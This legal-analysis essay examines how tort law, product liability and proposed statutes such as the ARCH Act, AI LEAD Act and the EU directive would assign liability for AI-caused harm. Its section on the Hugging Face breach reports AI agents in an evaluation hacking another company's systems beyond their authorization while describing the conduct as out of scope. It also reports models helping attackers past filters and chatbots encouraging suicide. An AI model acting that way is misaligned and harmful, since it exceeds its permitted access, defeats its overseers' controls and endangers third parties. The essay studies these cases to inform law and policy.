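After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, victims sued companies they blamed for supplying the ammonium nitrate in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1998, partly because such a bomb was so hard to build that few people could have done it. That reasoning could help the families suing D, because a developer has more reason to expect a difficult attack if its AI model lets many more people carry one out. Evidence that the model greatly helped the attacker would also help prove factual cause.

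The September 11 litigation is more encouraging for claimants. In 2003 a federal judge in New York allowed victims to sue airlines and airport security companies, despite the hijackers' crimes. Airport screening exists to keep hijackers off planes, and a crash is an obvious danger if screening fails. The families could make a similar argument about D's filter, which was meant to stop people from using the model for attacks.

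The RAND authors expect that states may disagree about AI misuse as they do about guns. Mackenzie Arnold is more pessimistic, arguing in a statement to the Senate that existing law will do too little to deter malicious and criminal uses of AI. Courts may answer some of these questions before any catastrophe. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), British Columbia has sued OpenAI in San Francisco over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. The province says the company could have prevented the shooting by telling police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. For now, whether the families can hold an AI company liable despite the attacker's crime could depend largely on which state's law applies.

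### Lost business

Suppose the city also closes its rail network for several weeks, and businesses lose another $6 billion. Unless the attack damaged their property, most of them would recover nothing, because negligence law generally doesn't compensate "pure economic loss", meaning financial loss that doesn't result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property.

The California Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Thousands of residents had moved out, and local businesses sued the gas company for the customers they had lost. The court unanimously ruled against them. It worried that there would be no sensible place to cut off liability, since a shop's lost sales also hurt its suppliers, their employees and so on.

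A negligence claim for the other $6 billion would very probably fail, so D would pay at most $4 billion of the $10 billion in losses, even if it lost on every other issue. An attack on a payment network or a power grid might cause mostly losses of this kind, and D might then pay for only a small fraction of the harm.

The claims for the 400 deaths are still worth a lot. If the families had a 3 in 4 chance of winning on each of duty, breach, factual cause and the intervening crime, and the four were independent, they would have about a 32% chance of winning overall. That would make a $4 billion claim worth about $1.3 billion on average, before legal costs. The RAND paper notes that a developer or its insurer will often have a strong reason to settle such a case, so a careless developer may still have to pay even though the law is uncertain.

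### When no human commits the crime

In the train station case, the attacker is clearly a murderer. But an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, can do harm that no human intended. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, according to the lawsuit described in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

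If a human had committed the breach, computer-crime law would be the obvious place to start. California's statute covers someone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission, and the main federal statute covers intentional access without authorization. Both assume a person whose state of mind a court can examine. METR, a research nonprofit that investigated the breach, found reasoning in which the AI agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". A court could normally attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, but it has no established way to do this with software, which isn't a legal person. And a human employee can be careless about a test without knowing that it will lead to a break-in.

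At a congressional panel in October 2026, participants warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful, although some statutes require only recklessness. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, thought courts should look at the company's conduct instead, and said that lawyers would go after the company, not the model.

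Negligence concerns the company's conduct and does not require intent. It is also becoming easier to argue that a developer should have foreseen an escape. Hawthorne (2026) notes in Law360 that leaders of prominent AI companies have said even the most sophisticated safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorized actions. But a hacked company's main harm may be staff time and lost business, so the rule on pure economic loss could bar its negligence claim.

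Ramakrishnan calls this kind of gap the "remedial black-hole problem". If a person hacks a company, the company can sue them for an intentional tort. If an AI agent does the same thing, an intentional tort claim may fail because nobody intended the hack, and a negligence claim may fail because nobody was physically injured. Product liability probably wouldn't fill the gap either, since it doesn't cover a model that the developer is using internally and hasn't supplied to anyone. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognize a duty to take care that AI agents don't do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

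The gap is smaller when someone dies. If an escaped agent shut down a hospital's computers and patients died, their families would be claiming for physical injury, and the developer would have no human criminal to blame. In those respects, they would have a stronger case than the families from the train station.

### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, 2026. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime statute by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing others to do so, taking data and introducing harmful code.

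Besides relying on what the agents "knew", LASST claims that OpenAI employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one believes is probably true. LASST points out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards against dangerous hacking for the test. It also says that on July 5 OpenAI took offline a system that the agents had compromised, then resumed testing on July 7, a few days before the breach. Resuming the tests could be LASST's best evidence if employees understood by then what the agents had done, but otherwise it looks more like negligence.

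LASST also cites section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which took effect in January 2026. The section bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". But it doesn't create a new kind of claim, and defendants can still present evidence about cause and foreseeability. LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST could argue that "nobody at OpenAI knew" is a version of the forbidden defense, but OpenAI has a good answer: the section covers who caused the harm, not what anyone knew.

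Section 1714.46 could matter more in a negligence case. Without it, a developer might argue that an agent's unexpected decision broke the causal link between the developer's carelessness and the harm, much as D could point to the attacker's decision. The section should prevent that argument, at least in its simplest form. It would not help the families from the train station, because the attacker was human.

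The computer-crime statute gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data. LASST says that, to its knowledge, no AI agent has hacked it, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant challenge a business practice because it violates some other law. The claimant still needs an injury of its own. LASST says it was injured because its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public on the breach.

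That may be enough to sue. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to one of Aetna's policies. But time spent preparing the lawsuit itself doesn't count, and OpenAI could argue that briefings by a legal advocacy group are close to lawsuit preparation.

According to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), LASST founder Tyler Whitmer decided that "somebody" had to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it wouldn't take legal action and Nvidia announced a deal to buy the company. Whether or not the deal influenced Hugging Face, a company that depends on other AI companies can have good commercial reasons not to sue one of them, and liability deters less if the obvious claimant doesn't sue.

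LASST wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorization, whether directly or through its agents. It isn't asking for damages, which the Unfair Competition Law doesn't offer to private claimants. For catastrophic risks, an injunction has one clear advantage over damages, because a court can issue it before anyone dies. But the word "knowingly" could cause the same difficulty again if another agent escapes and OpenAI says it didn't know. LASST also wants the court to forbid unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm, which could cover how OpenAI runs its tests.

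OpenAI called the breach "a serious incident" but said the lawsuit is "completely without merit". No court appears to have ruled on it yet.

### Which obstacles come from scale

The parents in a chatbot suicide case have the same basic problems with breach and factual cause as the families from the train station. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, also has to deal with an intervening crime. The gap for purely economic loss can also affect routine claims. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer's negligence leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, who may be unable to recover from anyone under current negligence law. A legislature that fixed any of these problems would help claimants in both everyday and catastrophic cases.

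Other problems arise mainly when there are many victims. Judges are more likely to worry about crushing liability, and lost business can be a much larger share of the harm. A disaster that crosses state lines could also expose the developer to lawsuits under many different rules, so the developer might be liable for a death in one state but not for a death in the next, although the same mistake caused both.

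Factual cause also works differently when one event harms all the victims. If D's chatbot contributes to 400 separate injuries, claimants with good evidence can win while others lose, so D will pay for some of the harm. After a single attack, all 400 families must prove the same thing about the same attacker. They can share the cost of experts, but if the evidence shows a 45% chance that the model made the difference, none of them gets anything.

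## Choosing between negligence, defect and strict liability

Anyone drafting an AI liability bill has to decide what claimants must prove. The bill could leave developers under ordinary negligence law. It could treat their models as products, as the AI LEAD Act would, and require proof of a defect. Or it could make developers pay for harm their models cause even if nobody was careless and nothing was defective.

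### The Hand formula

In 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with its cargo of flour while the man who should have been aboard was ashore. Judge Learned Hand, who also wrote the 1932 tugboat ruling, used the case to express negligence as a formula. He reasoned that an owner is negligent if he omits a precaution that costs less than the chance of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss. Economists have since refined the formula to compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent.

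Precaution P costs developer D $300 million a year. It halves a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which prevents an average of $500 million of harm a year. It also halves a 1 in 20 chance of a $200 million near miss, which prevents another $5 million. Since P prevents $505 million of harm and costs $300 million, D is negligent if it doesn't take P.

Now suppose that D could pay any award, and that the court could see everything, including whether P would have stopped a particular accident. These would be D's average yearly costs from catastrophes and near misses:

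| | Without P | With P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | $505 million in damages | $300 million for P |
| Strict liability | $1,010 million in damages | $300 million for P and $505 million in damages |

D saves $205 million by adopting P under either rule, which is exactly what society gains from it. The rules differ only in who bears the $505 million of harm that P doesn't prevent. Under negligence the victims bear it, and under strict liability D does. That matters a lot for compensation, but so far it makes no difference to deterrence. (In reality D could pay only 5% of the damages from its catastrophe, and neither rule solves that problem.)

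### Where the two rules part

Real courts have much less information. Suppose D's engineers know of a $50 million change to the training process that nobody outside the company has thought of. It would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, preventing $100 million of expected harm a year. Under negligence law, D won't be held liable for skipping the change, because the families can't tell a jury about a precaution they have never heard of. Under strict liability, D would save $100 million in expected damages by spending $50 million.

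Weil adds that strict liability is easier for courts to apply, since they don't have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field. This is true, but courts have long handled technical evidence about machines and medicines. A legislature could also keep negligence and make the developer prove that it was careful, which would help claimants who can't see inside the company. Shifting the burden of proof wouldn't help with precautions nobody has discovered yet.

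The rules also have different effects on whether a developer releases a model at all, a decision courts rarely consider in a negligence case. Suppose the $505 million of harm that remains after P all comes from one new model, and D expects to earn $400 million a year from it after paying for P. Under negligence, D releases the model, because a careful developer owes nothing. Under strict liability, D would expect to lose $105 million a year, so it would wait for better safeguards. Weil thinks waiting may sometimes be responsible, even for a developer that already uses the best methods available.

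Strict liability also gives D a reason to look for better methods. If D found a way to halve the risk that remains after P, it would save about $250 million a year in damages. Under negligence, the discovery would save D nothing and might cost it money, because a court could then expect D to use the new method. Weil considers this advantage unique to strict liability, since reasonable care requires only well-established practices. But he concedes in his Noema essay that safety research is a public good: one company pays for it and everyone benefits. D would save nothing when its research made rivals' models safer, so it would probably still do too little.

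These advantages are smaller for routine injuries, where frequent cases give judges and experts data for the Hand formula.

### What counts as a defective model?

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes "Restatements" that summarize the law and are often followed by courts. Under its 1998 Restatement on product liability, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. This test is close to the Hand formula, applied to a product instead of a person's conduct.

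The test works well for a ladder, because an engineer can draw a wider base, work out what it would cost and check whether the ladder still tips over. But a language model's behavior comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and an expert usually can't point to the numbers that led it to help an attacker. The claimant may have to propose different training data or a different training method, and trying either could be extremely expensive. The new model would also differ from the old one in many unrelated ways. For instance, it might refuse all questions about viruses, which would make it less useful to a nurse.

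Claimants should find it easier to criticize the parts around the model, such as age checks, account monitoring and filters. The families from the train station could have an expert run the attacker's messages through D's filter a thousand times, and through a rival's. If D's filter blocked 40% of the attempts and the rival's blocked 95% without refusing many more innocent requests, the families would have a fairly ordinary design defect case. But if every known filter failed, they would have no alternative to offer, and D would escape liability for much the same reason as under negligence. The Future of Life Institute calls proof of a defect "a significant hurdle", which seems right for a new kind of failure.

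A manufacturing defect, like the kettle's missing screw, arises when something goes wrong in making one particular copy, but every user of an AI model got the same model. This makes it hard for a claimant to avoid the design test by arguing that an output which breaks the developer's own published rules is a manufacturing defect.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

European claimants don't have to identify a better design. Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's ability to keep learning after its release.

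The directive covers only products that first reach the EU market, or first go into use there, after December 8, 2026. (The original text gave December 9, and the EU corrected it in May.) Models released earlier stay under the 1985 rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update could bring an older product under the new rules. Developers update their models often, so this exception could matter a great deal.

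The directive now explicitly treats software as a product. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), this includes cloud software, and AI system providers count as manufacturers. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

Only human beings can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm:

- death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm
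- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work

The directive would cover the teenager whom D's model injured during the bad week. It would not cover the rejected job applicants, or the plumber with the invented criminal record unless the ordeal made him ill. The families of the 400 people killed at the station could claim, but the businesses that lost customers could not. So the directive applies the same standard to one death as to hundreds, and it excludes many routine injuries that cause no physical or psychological harm. It also excludes nuclear accidents covered by international conventions, so even this very general law leaves one kind of catastrophe to a separate regime.

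The directive makes proof easier for claimants. Once they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, claimants can get a presumption of defect, causation or both by showing that what they allege is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

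The directive also bars a manufacturer from reducing its liability by pointing to the act of a third party, so in the train station case the attacker's crime would not excuse D if a defect in its model also caused the deaths. Neither contracts nor national laws can limit what D owes the injured. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that the directive removes the financial caps the old rules allowed.

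But a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This "state-of-the-art" defense could undo much of the directive's strictness in a catastrophe, since a developer can most plausibly call a failure undiscoverable when it is unprecedented. The defense has limits, though. A manufacturer can't rely on its own ignorance if others could have discovered the defect. If D still controls the model, knowledge gained after the release counts too. And the defense doesn't cover defects that are known but hard to fix. Developers have known for years that users can get around their safeguards, so D could hardly call that weakness undiscoverable.

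Countries can depart from the defense to some extent. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and several others are keeping it, some with exceptions for particular sectors, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026). Finland's draft law omits it, as current Finnish law does.

The directive doesn't apply directly, so claimants also need their own country to have passed a law implementing it. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Germany published its act on October 27. German courts will be able to order suppliers and regulators to hand over evidence, and will be able to have an expert examine source code or training data before the other side sees it (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026).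 Five days before the deadline, Austria's parliament still had no government bill before it (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. It could have helped with injuries that product liability doesn't cover, such as discrimination. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The plumber and the job applicants therefore have to rely on other laws, most of them national.

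Britain may follow the EU's approach to software. In October 2026 the Law Commission of England and Wales proposed extending strict product liability to AI systems. Legal 500's *First Sight Of Landmark Proposals To Reshape Product Liability* (2026) reports that courts would get non-binding principles for judging defects, including weighing a product's risks against its benefits. That would bring British law somewhat closer to the Hand formula.

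### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, takes nearly the opposite approach. This model bill for state legislatures, published in July 2026, covers only catastrophic harm: 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure or other assets on which the state's security, economy or health depends. Deaths and injuries can be counted from one event or added up across all of one developer's models over 12 months. Above the threshold, the developer is liable without proof of fault or defect. It can't defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Victims can sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering the injury, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties and injunctions.

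The bill applies only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, a figure that each state could adjust. The model must also be capable in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Models built for a single narrow task are exempt.

The bill has a separate rule for developers who release open weights, meaning they publish the numbers that make up the trained model so that anyone can run or alter it. These developers are strictly liable for catastrophic harm from the model or its descendants, but only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable and happened within five years of the release. The bill sets neither limit for closed models.

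The ARCH Act would help the families from the train station because they would no longer have to prove duty or breach. In the earlier example, they had a 3 in 4 chance on each of duty, breach, factual cause and the intervening crime, or about 32% overall. Without the first two, their chance would rise to about 56%, and their $4 billion claim would be worth about $2.25 billion on average instead of $1.3 billion. Factual cause should also get easier to prove. The families would not be blaming the filter, so D could no longer argue that a better one would have failed too. But D could still argue that the attacker would have used another company's model. It could also blame the attacker, because the bill has no provision on crimes by third parties.

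The bill leaves all other claims in place. A bereaved parent could still sue for negligence or product liability, and so could the survivors of a catastrophe.

### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

Under a more recent Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and only if it is not in common usage.

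Weil argues that frontier AI belongs in this category mainly because nobody knows how to make very capable models reliably safe, so a developer can take reasonable care, following every known practice, and still put the public at serious risk. He quotes a letter to California lawmakers in which Anthropic, a leading developer, wrote that in AI safety "best practices are the subject of original scientific research". The Future of Life Institute adds that a small number of companies create the danger and profit from it.

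A skeptical judge could answer that blasting has injured people for centuries, while no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe and experts disagree about whether one will. That is a good reason for a court to hesitate, but a weaker objection to a statute such as the ARCH Act, under which a developer pays damages only if its model causes a catastrophe. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible should expect the rule to cost very little beyond legal advice and perhaps insurance.

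A more serious difficulty is that the models are general-purpose. Dynamite is dangerous whenever someone sets it off, but people mostly use language models for tasks like homework and computer code. Very few companies train frontier models, which suggests the activity is uncommon. But the Restatement's commentary treats power lines as in common usage because they reach nearly every home, even though a single company may run them, and chatbots are becoming similarly widespread. A court that took the comparison seriously would probably refuse to apply strict liability. Supporters of strict liability therefore have a better chance with legislatures, which can declare the activity abnormally dangerous.

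Critics also worry about lost benefits. Weil replies that strict liability slows a developer down only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, and that customers can cover the cost through higher prices. But strict liability can still block a release that would be good for society. Suppose the new model that would earn D $400 million and cause $505 million of expected harm also brought $300 million of benefits to people who never pay D, such as patients who get a new drug sooner. Society would gain $195 million from its release, but D would expect to lose $105 million under strict liability and so wouldn't release it. Weil proposes subsidizing such benefits directly, and a subsidy of just over $105 million would be enough here. But the government would have to identify the right models and pay the subsidy, and a legislature could easily pass the liability rule without funding it.

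Strict liability is even harder to apply to open releases. A developer that has published its weights can't block an attacker's account or recall the model, and it may earn nothing from the people who download it. Strict liability could therefore end the open release of frontier models. Supporters of strict liability can reply that a developer should be especially careful before giving up control of a dangerous model. The ARCH Act softens the rule with a five-year limit and a foreseeability test, but five years is a long time to be liable for a model that strangers can modify. As Weil points out, an open release can also cause harm by helping other companies catch up and pushing the leaders to rush, but no court would hold the original developer liable for what the leaders then did.

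If developers always pay, users might become careless, and it seems unfair to charge D for a murderer's decision. These objections are fairly weak in the train station case, because the attacker would still face prison, he has no money to pay the families, and the victims could not have protected themselves. They are stronger for routine injuries, where the injured person is often the user. But a strict rule can take account of misuse, as the EU directive does by letting courts reduce damages when the injured person was partly at fault.

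### Can the standard depend on the death toll?

Suppose the attack on the station kills 97 people on the first day and leaves 20 others in intensive care. Nobody knows yet whether the ARCH Act applies, but the families can sue for negligence at once and add a strict liability claim if the toll reaches 100. The six-year limit gives them plenty of time to add that claim, so the threshold is workable in this sense.

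It would still cause trouble. D would have a strong reason to settle early, and families who accepted a low offer in the first month couldn't reopen the settlement if three more people died the next month. If the hundredth victim had a weak heart, the lawyers would fight over what killed him. At $10 million per death and the chances of success given above, D would pay an average of about $313 million for 99 deaths and $563 million for 100, so the finding on that one death would change D's average cost by about $250 million.

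The 12-month rule is worse. If the hundredth death in a year were a suicide involving a chatbot, the families of the other 99 people could also claim strict liability, but only after someone had proved that D's models caused all 100 deaths. That could require 100 separate trials on causation before any family could use the easier standard.

The ARCH Act also leaves unclear whether strict liability is limited to catastrophes. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, frontier development is ultra-hazardous "only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm". But the Act itself declares the activity abnormally dangerous without that condition, and it preserves all common-law claims. A lawyer for a single injured user could therefore argue that common-law strict liability covers that user too. A judge would probably disagree, because the Act's thresholds would then be nearly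 pointless, but it would be better for a legislature to settle the question.

Other laws switch between standards without these problems. Under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights, an airline must pay roughly the first $200,000 of proven damages for each passenger killed in an accident, however careful it was. It can avoid paying the rest by proving that it was not negligent. The treaty sets this threshold for each victim separately, so a court can apply it without first knowing how many people died.

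The bigger problem for deterrence is that D's near misses would fall below the ARCH Act's threshold unless they disrupted critical infrastructure, because they have fewer than 100 victims and cost $200 million. They would stay under ordinary law, although they are 50 times as frequent as the catastrophe. The Act would apply to the $1 trillion catastrophe, but D can pay only 5% of those damages. It would do the most good for events in between, such as the attack on the station, which are large enough to pass the threshold but small enough for D to afford.

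A legislature could instead draw the line by the kind of danger, as the common law already does for blasting. A blaster is strictly liable if flying rock hits a cyclist, but not if his truck does, because trucks are not what makes blasting unusually dangerous. Developers could be strictly liable for physical harm whenever a model gives serious help with a weapon or escapes their control, however many people die. Courts would find it hard to define "serious help", but they could do so without waiting for the final toll. The rule would also cover near-catastrophes that involved the same dangers and hurt someone.

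## Dividing liability between developers and deployers

The company that trains an AI model, the developer, is often not the one that puts it to use, the deployer. For example, an employer might tune a developer's model to rank job applicants, or an airline might use it to answer customers' questions. If someone gets hurt, the law has to decide whether the developer, the deployer or both should pay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that creators should be liable for what they build. But as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, current law doesn't settle whether the developer or the user is to blame when an AI agent goes rogue.

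### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. A carmaker can fit better brakes far more cheaply than drivers can, but only the driver can slow down in the rain. So who should pay depends on which precaution was missing.

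Suppose an employer tunes developer D's model on records of the people it has hired, most of whom were young, and the tuned model scores older applicants lower, costing them $300,000 a year in wages. The employer could catch the problem by comparing pass rates by age, which would cost it $20,000 a year. D doesn't know the applicants' ages, so the same check would cost it perhaps $100,000 a year. The employer should pay for the harm because it can run the check for a fifth of what D would spend.

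Now suppose the bias was already in D's hiring product, and 1,000 employers use the product without changing it. Checking it separately would cost them $20 million altogether, while D could test it once for, say, $500,000, so D should pay. Derek Mobley's suit against Workday is closer to this version, since he blames one vendor for rejections by many employers.

A companion chatbot run by its own developer is a simpler case because one company writes the characters, stores the conversations and decides who can sign up. The company's software can scan a child's chats automatically, whereas parents would have to read thousands of messages to supervise them.

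When the base model has a dangerous capability, the developer is again the cheapest avoider, even if several companies are involved. Suppose a tutoring company builds a chemistry app on D's model, and the attacker from the train station gets his instructions through it. The tutoring company can't tell what dangerous knowledge the model contains and couldn't remove it anyway. D's precaution P would protect every app for $300 million a year. If D's 3,000 deployers had to pay for the harm instead, P would save them $505 million a year in total but only about $168,000 each. They could jointly pay D to adopt P, but each would do better if the others paid.

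Strictly speaking, the attacker was the cheapest avoider, because he only had to refrain from attacking. Stone (2026) describes a similar problem in an everyday case in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* A woman alleges that an AI chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images, and she has sued the company behind the chatbot but not the users who wrote the prompts. Those users may be hard to identify, and a single filter could stop many of them. Liability should therefore fall on the cheapest avoider whom the law can find and influence.

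Pearson (2026), in the Arizona State Law Journal, goes further and argues for shielding end users from negligence claims because AI models are so complex and unpredictable. That seems fair to someone whose chatbot does harm without warning, but it is harder to justify for a user who gives an agent his company's passwords and leaves it running overnight.

### When both companies are at fault

Suppose a startup licenses a model from a developer, D, for a companion app. The startup writes a character that begs users not to leave, and it skips age checks. D has done little to stop the model from going along with talk of suicide. After a teenager's death, a court awards his family $10 million and finds D 70% responsible and the startup 30%.

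If each company owes only its own share and the startup is bankrupt, the family gets $7 million. Under joint and several liability, each defendant is liable for the whole award, so the family can collect all $10 million from D. D can then ask the startup for $3 million, but if the startup can't pay, D bears that loss instead of the family. This gives D a reason to care whether its customers check ages and carry insurance. But the rule can make a company with a small share of the blame pay for everything, and many states have restricted it.

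Courts would still need a way to set each party's share. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes communication professor Martin Hilbert's proposal to trace responsibility through five layers of human choices: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the monitoring afterward. The list would help a court avoid overlooking anyone, but it doesn't show how much weight each choice deserves.

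Splitting damages can also weaken deterrence under strict liability. Suppose D had to pay half the damages from its catastrophes and near misses, and its deployers the other half, however careful they all were. Even if D could afford any award, P would save D only $252.5 million a year, so D wouldn't spend $300 million on P. Negligence largely avoids this problem, because deployers who took reasonable care owe nothing and a careless D has to pay all the damages. A legislature that wants strict liability for a danger only the developer can control should therefore make the developer liable for all the damages.

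### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced this bill, *S. 2937* (2025), in the U.S. Senate on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compared AI companies to a toy car maker that parents can sue if a defective car injures their child.

Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a claimant can win against a developer by proving that one of these things caused the harm:

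- The developer didn't take reasonable care over the design.
- The developer didn't take reasonable care over instructions or warnings.
- The product broke an express warranty, meaning a specific promise about it.
- The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

A developer whose product was defective in this sense is liable even if it took every possible care. "Design" includes the choice of training data and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. This would help the families from the train station, because D couldn't escape liability by arguing that it never meant its model to understand weapons.

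The bill draws partly on a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group with many conservative state legislators, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Claimants who blame a design generally have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable", which the bill does not define. But this requirement refers to the claim for careless design, not to the claim for a defective product, and lawyers would surely test whether they could avoid it by claiming strict liability instead. A court could also infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause.

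The bill covers financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress as well as physical injury, so the plumber with the invented criminal record would have a claim, subject to the constitutional limits on defamation. The $6 billion of business lost after the station attack seems to count too. However, the section that creates the right to sue mentions only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, so an incorporated shop might not be able to sue in its own name, although the bill's headings refer to "harm to business or consumer".

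Most deployers would escape liability. A deployer counts as a developer only if it intentionally misuses the system or substantially modifies it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change to the system's purpose, use or design that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated. Other deployers can ask the court to dismiss them from the suit, and the court must do so if the developer is a party and can pay.

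That works well for the tutoring company but badly for the employer with the biased hiring tool. If D sells tuning as a service, D has authorized the change, so the employer could leave the suit even though it could have caught the bias by spending $20,000. The older applicants could still sue the employer under civil-rights law, but D would be the only defendant left under the AI LEAD Act.

If the claimants can't sue the developer because it is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, however, the deployer owes whatever the developer would have owed. This rule makes sense for an American business that offers its customers a chatbot from an obscure foreign developer, because it gives the business a reason to choose its suppliers carefully. But if a $1 trillion catastrophe bankrupted D, the tutoring company could be liable for D's mistakes. It could seek reimbursement from D, but D would have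 little or nothing left. The victims would gain almost nothing, and the tutoring company could have protected itself only by not using D's model.

If both companies contributed to the harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This is close to a contradiction, since joint and several liability normally makes each defendant liable for all of the harm. In the companion app case, the family would argue that D owes $10 million, and D would argue that it owes $7 million. Congress should settle which reading is correct before passing the bill.

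The bill would also ban terms that waive rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability, both in developers' contracts with deployers and in terms and conditions for users. It would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the injury happened earlier. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that this raises concerns about fairness and due process. Applying the law retroactively could compensate families who haven't yet sued, but it can't deter past conduct.

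### Three proposals from 2026

Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act on March 18, 2026. Its liability provisions closely resemble those of the AI LEAD Act, judging by the summary in Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, and deployers would count as developers if they substantially modified or intentionally misused a system. The draft would create a duty of care for chatbots, repeal Section 230 after two years, and fine developers of advanced systems at least $1 million a day if they skipped mandatory federal evaluations. It would therefore leave injuries mostly to lawsuits and use federal evaluations to address the dangers of advanced systems.

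Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026, and have introduced it, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The bill covers only hacking and divides responsibility by what each company knew. According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, an agent's operator would be liable for knowingly running one that "recklessly" causes hacking damage. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack.

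Describing software as reckless is odd, because recklessness normally means that a person consciously ignored a serious risk. Hawley was clearer in an earlier op-ed, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, where he wrote that users should be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

The different standards for developers and operators make sense. A business that rents an agent to do its bookkeeping may not know that the agent can break into a bank, but the developer can test for that before selling it. The bill would also suit the Hugging Face breach better than the computer-crime statute in the LASST lawsuit. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, so it knew about them. The dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, and nobody would have to prove that an employee knew about the break-in.

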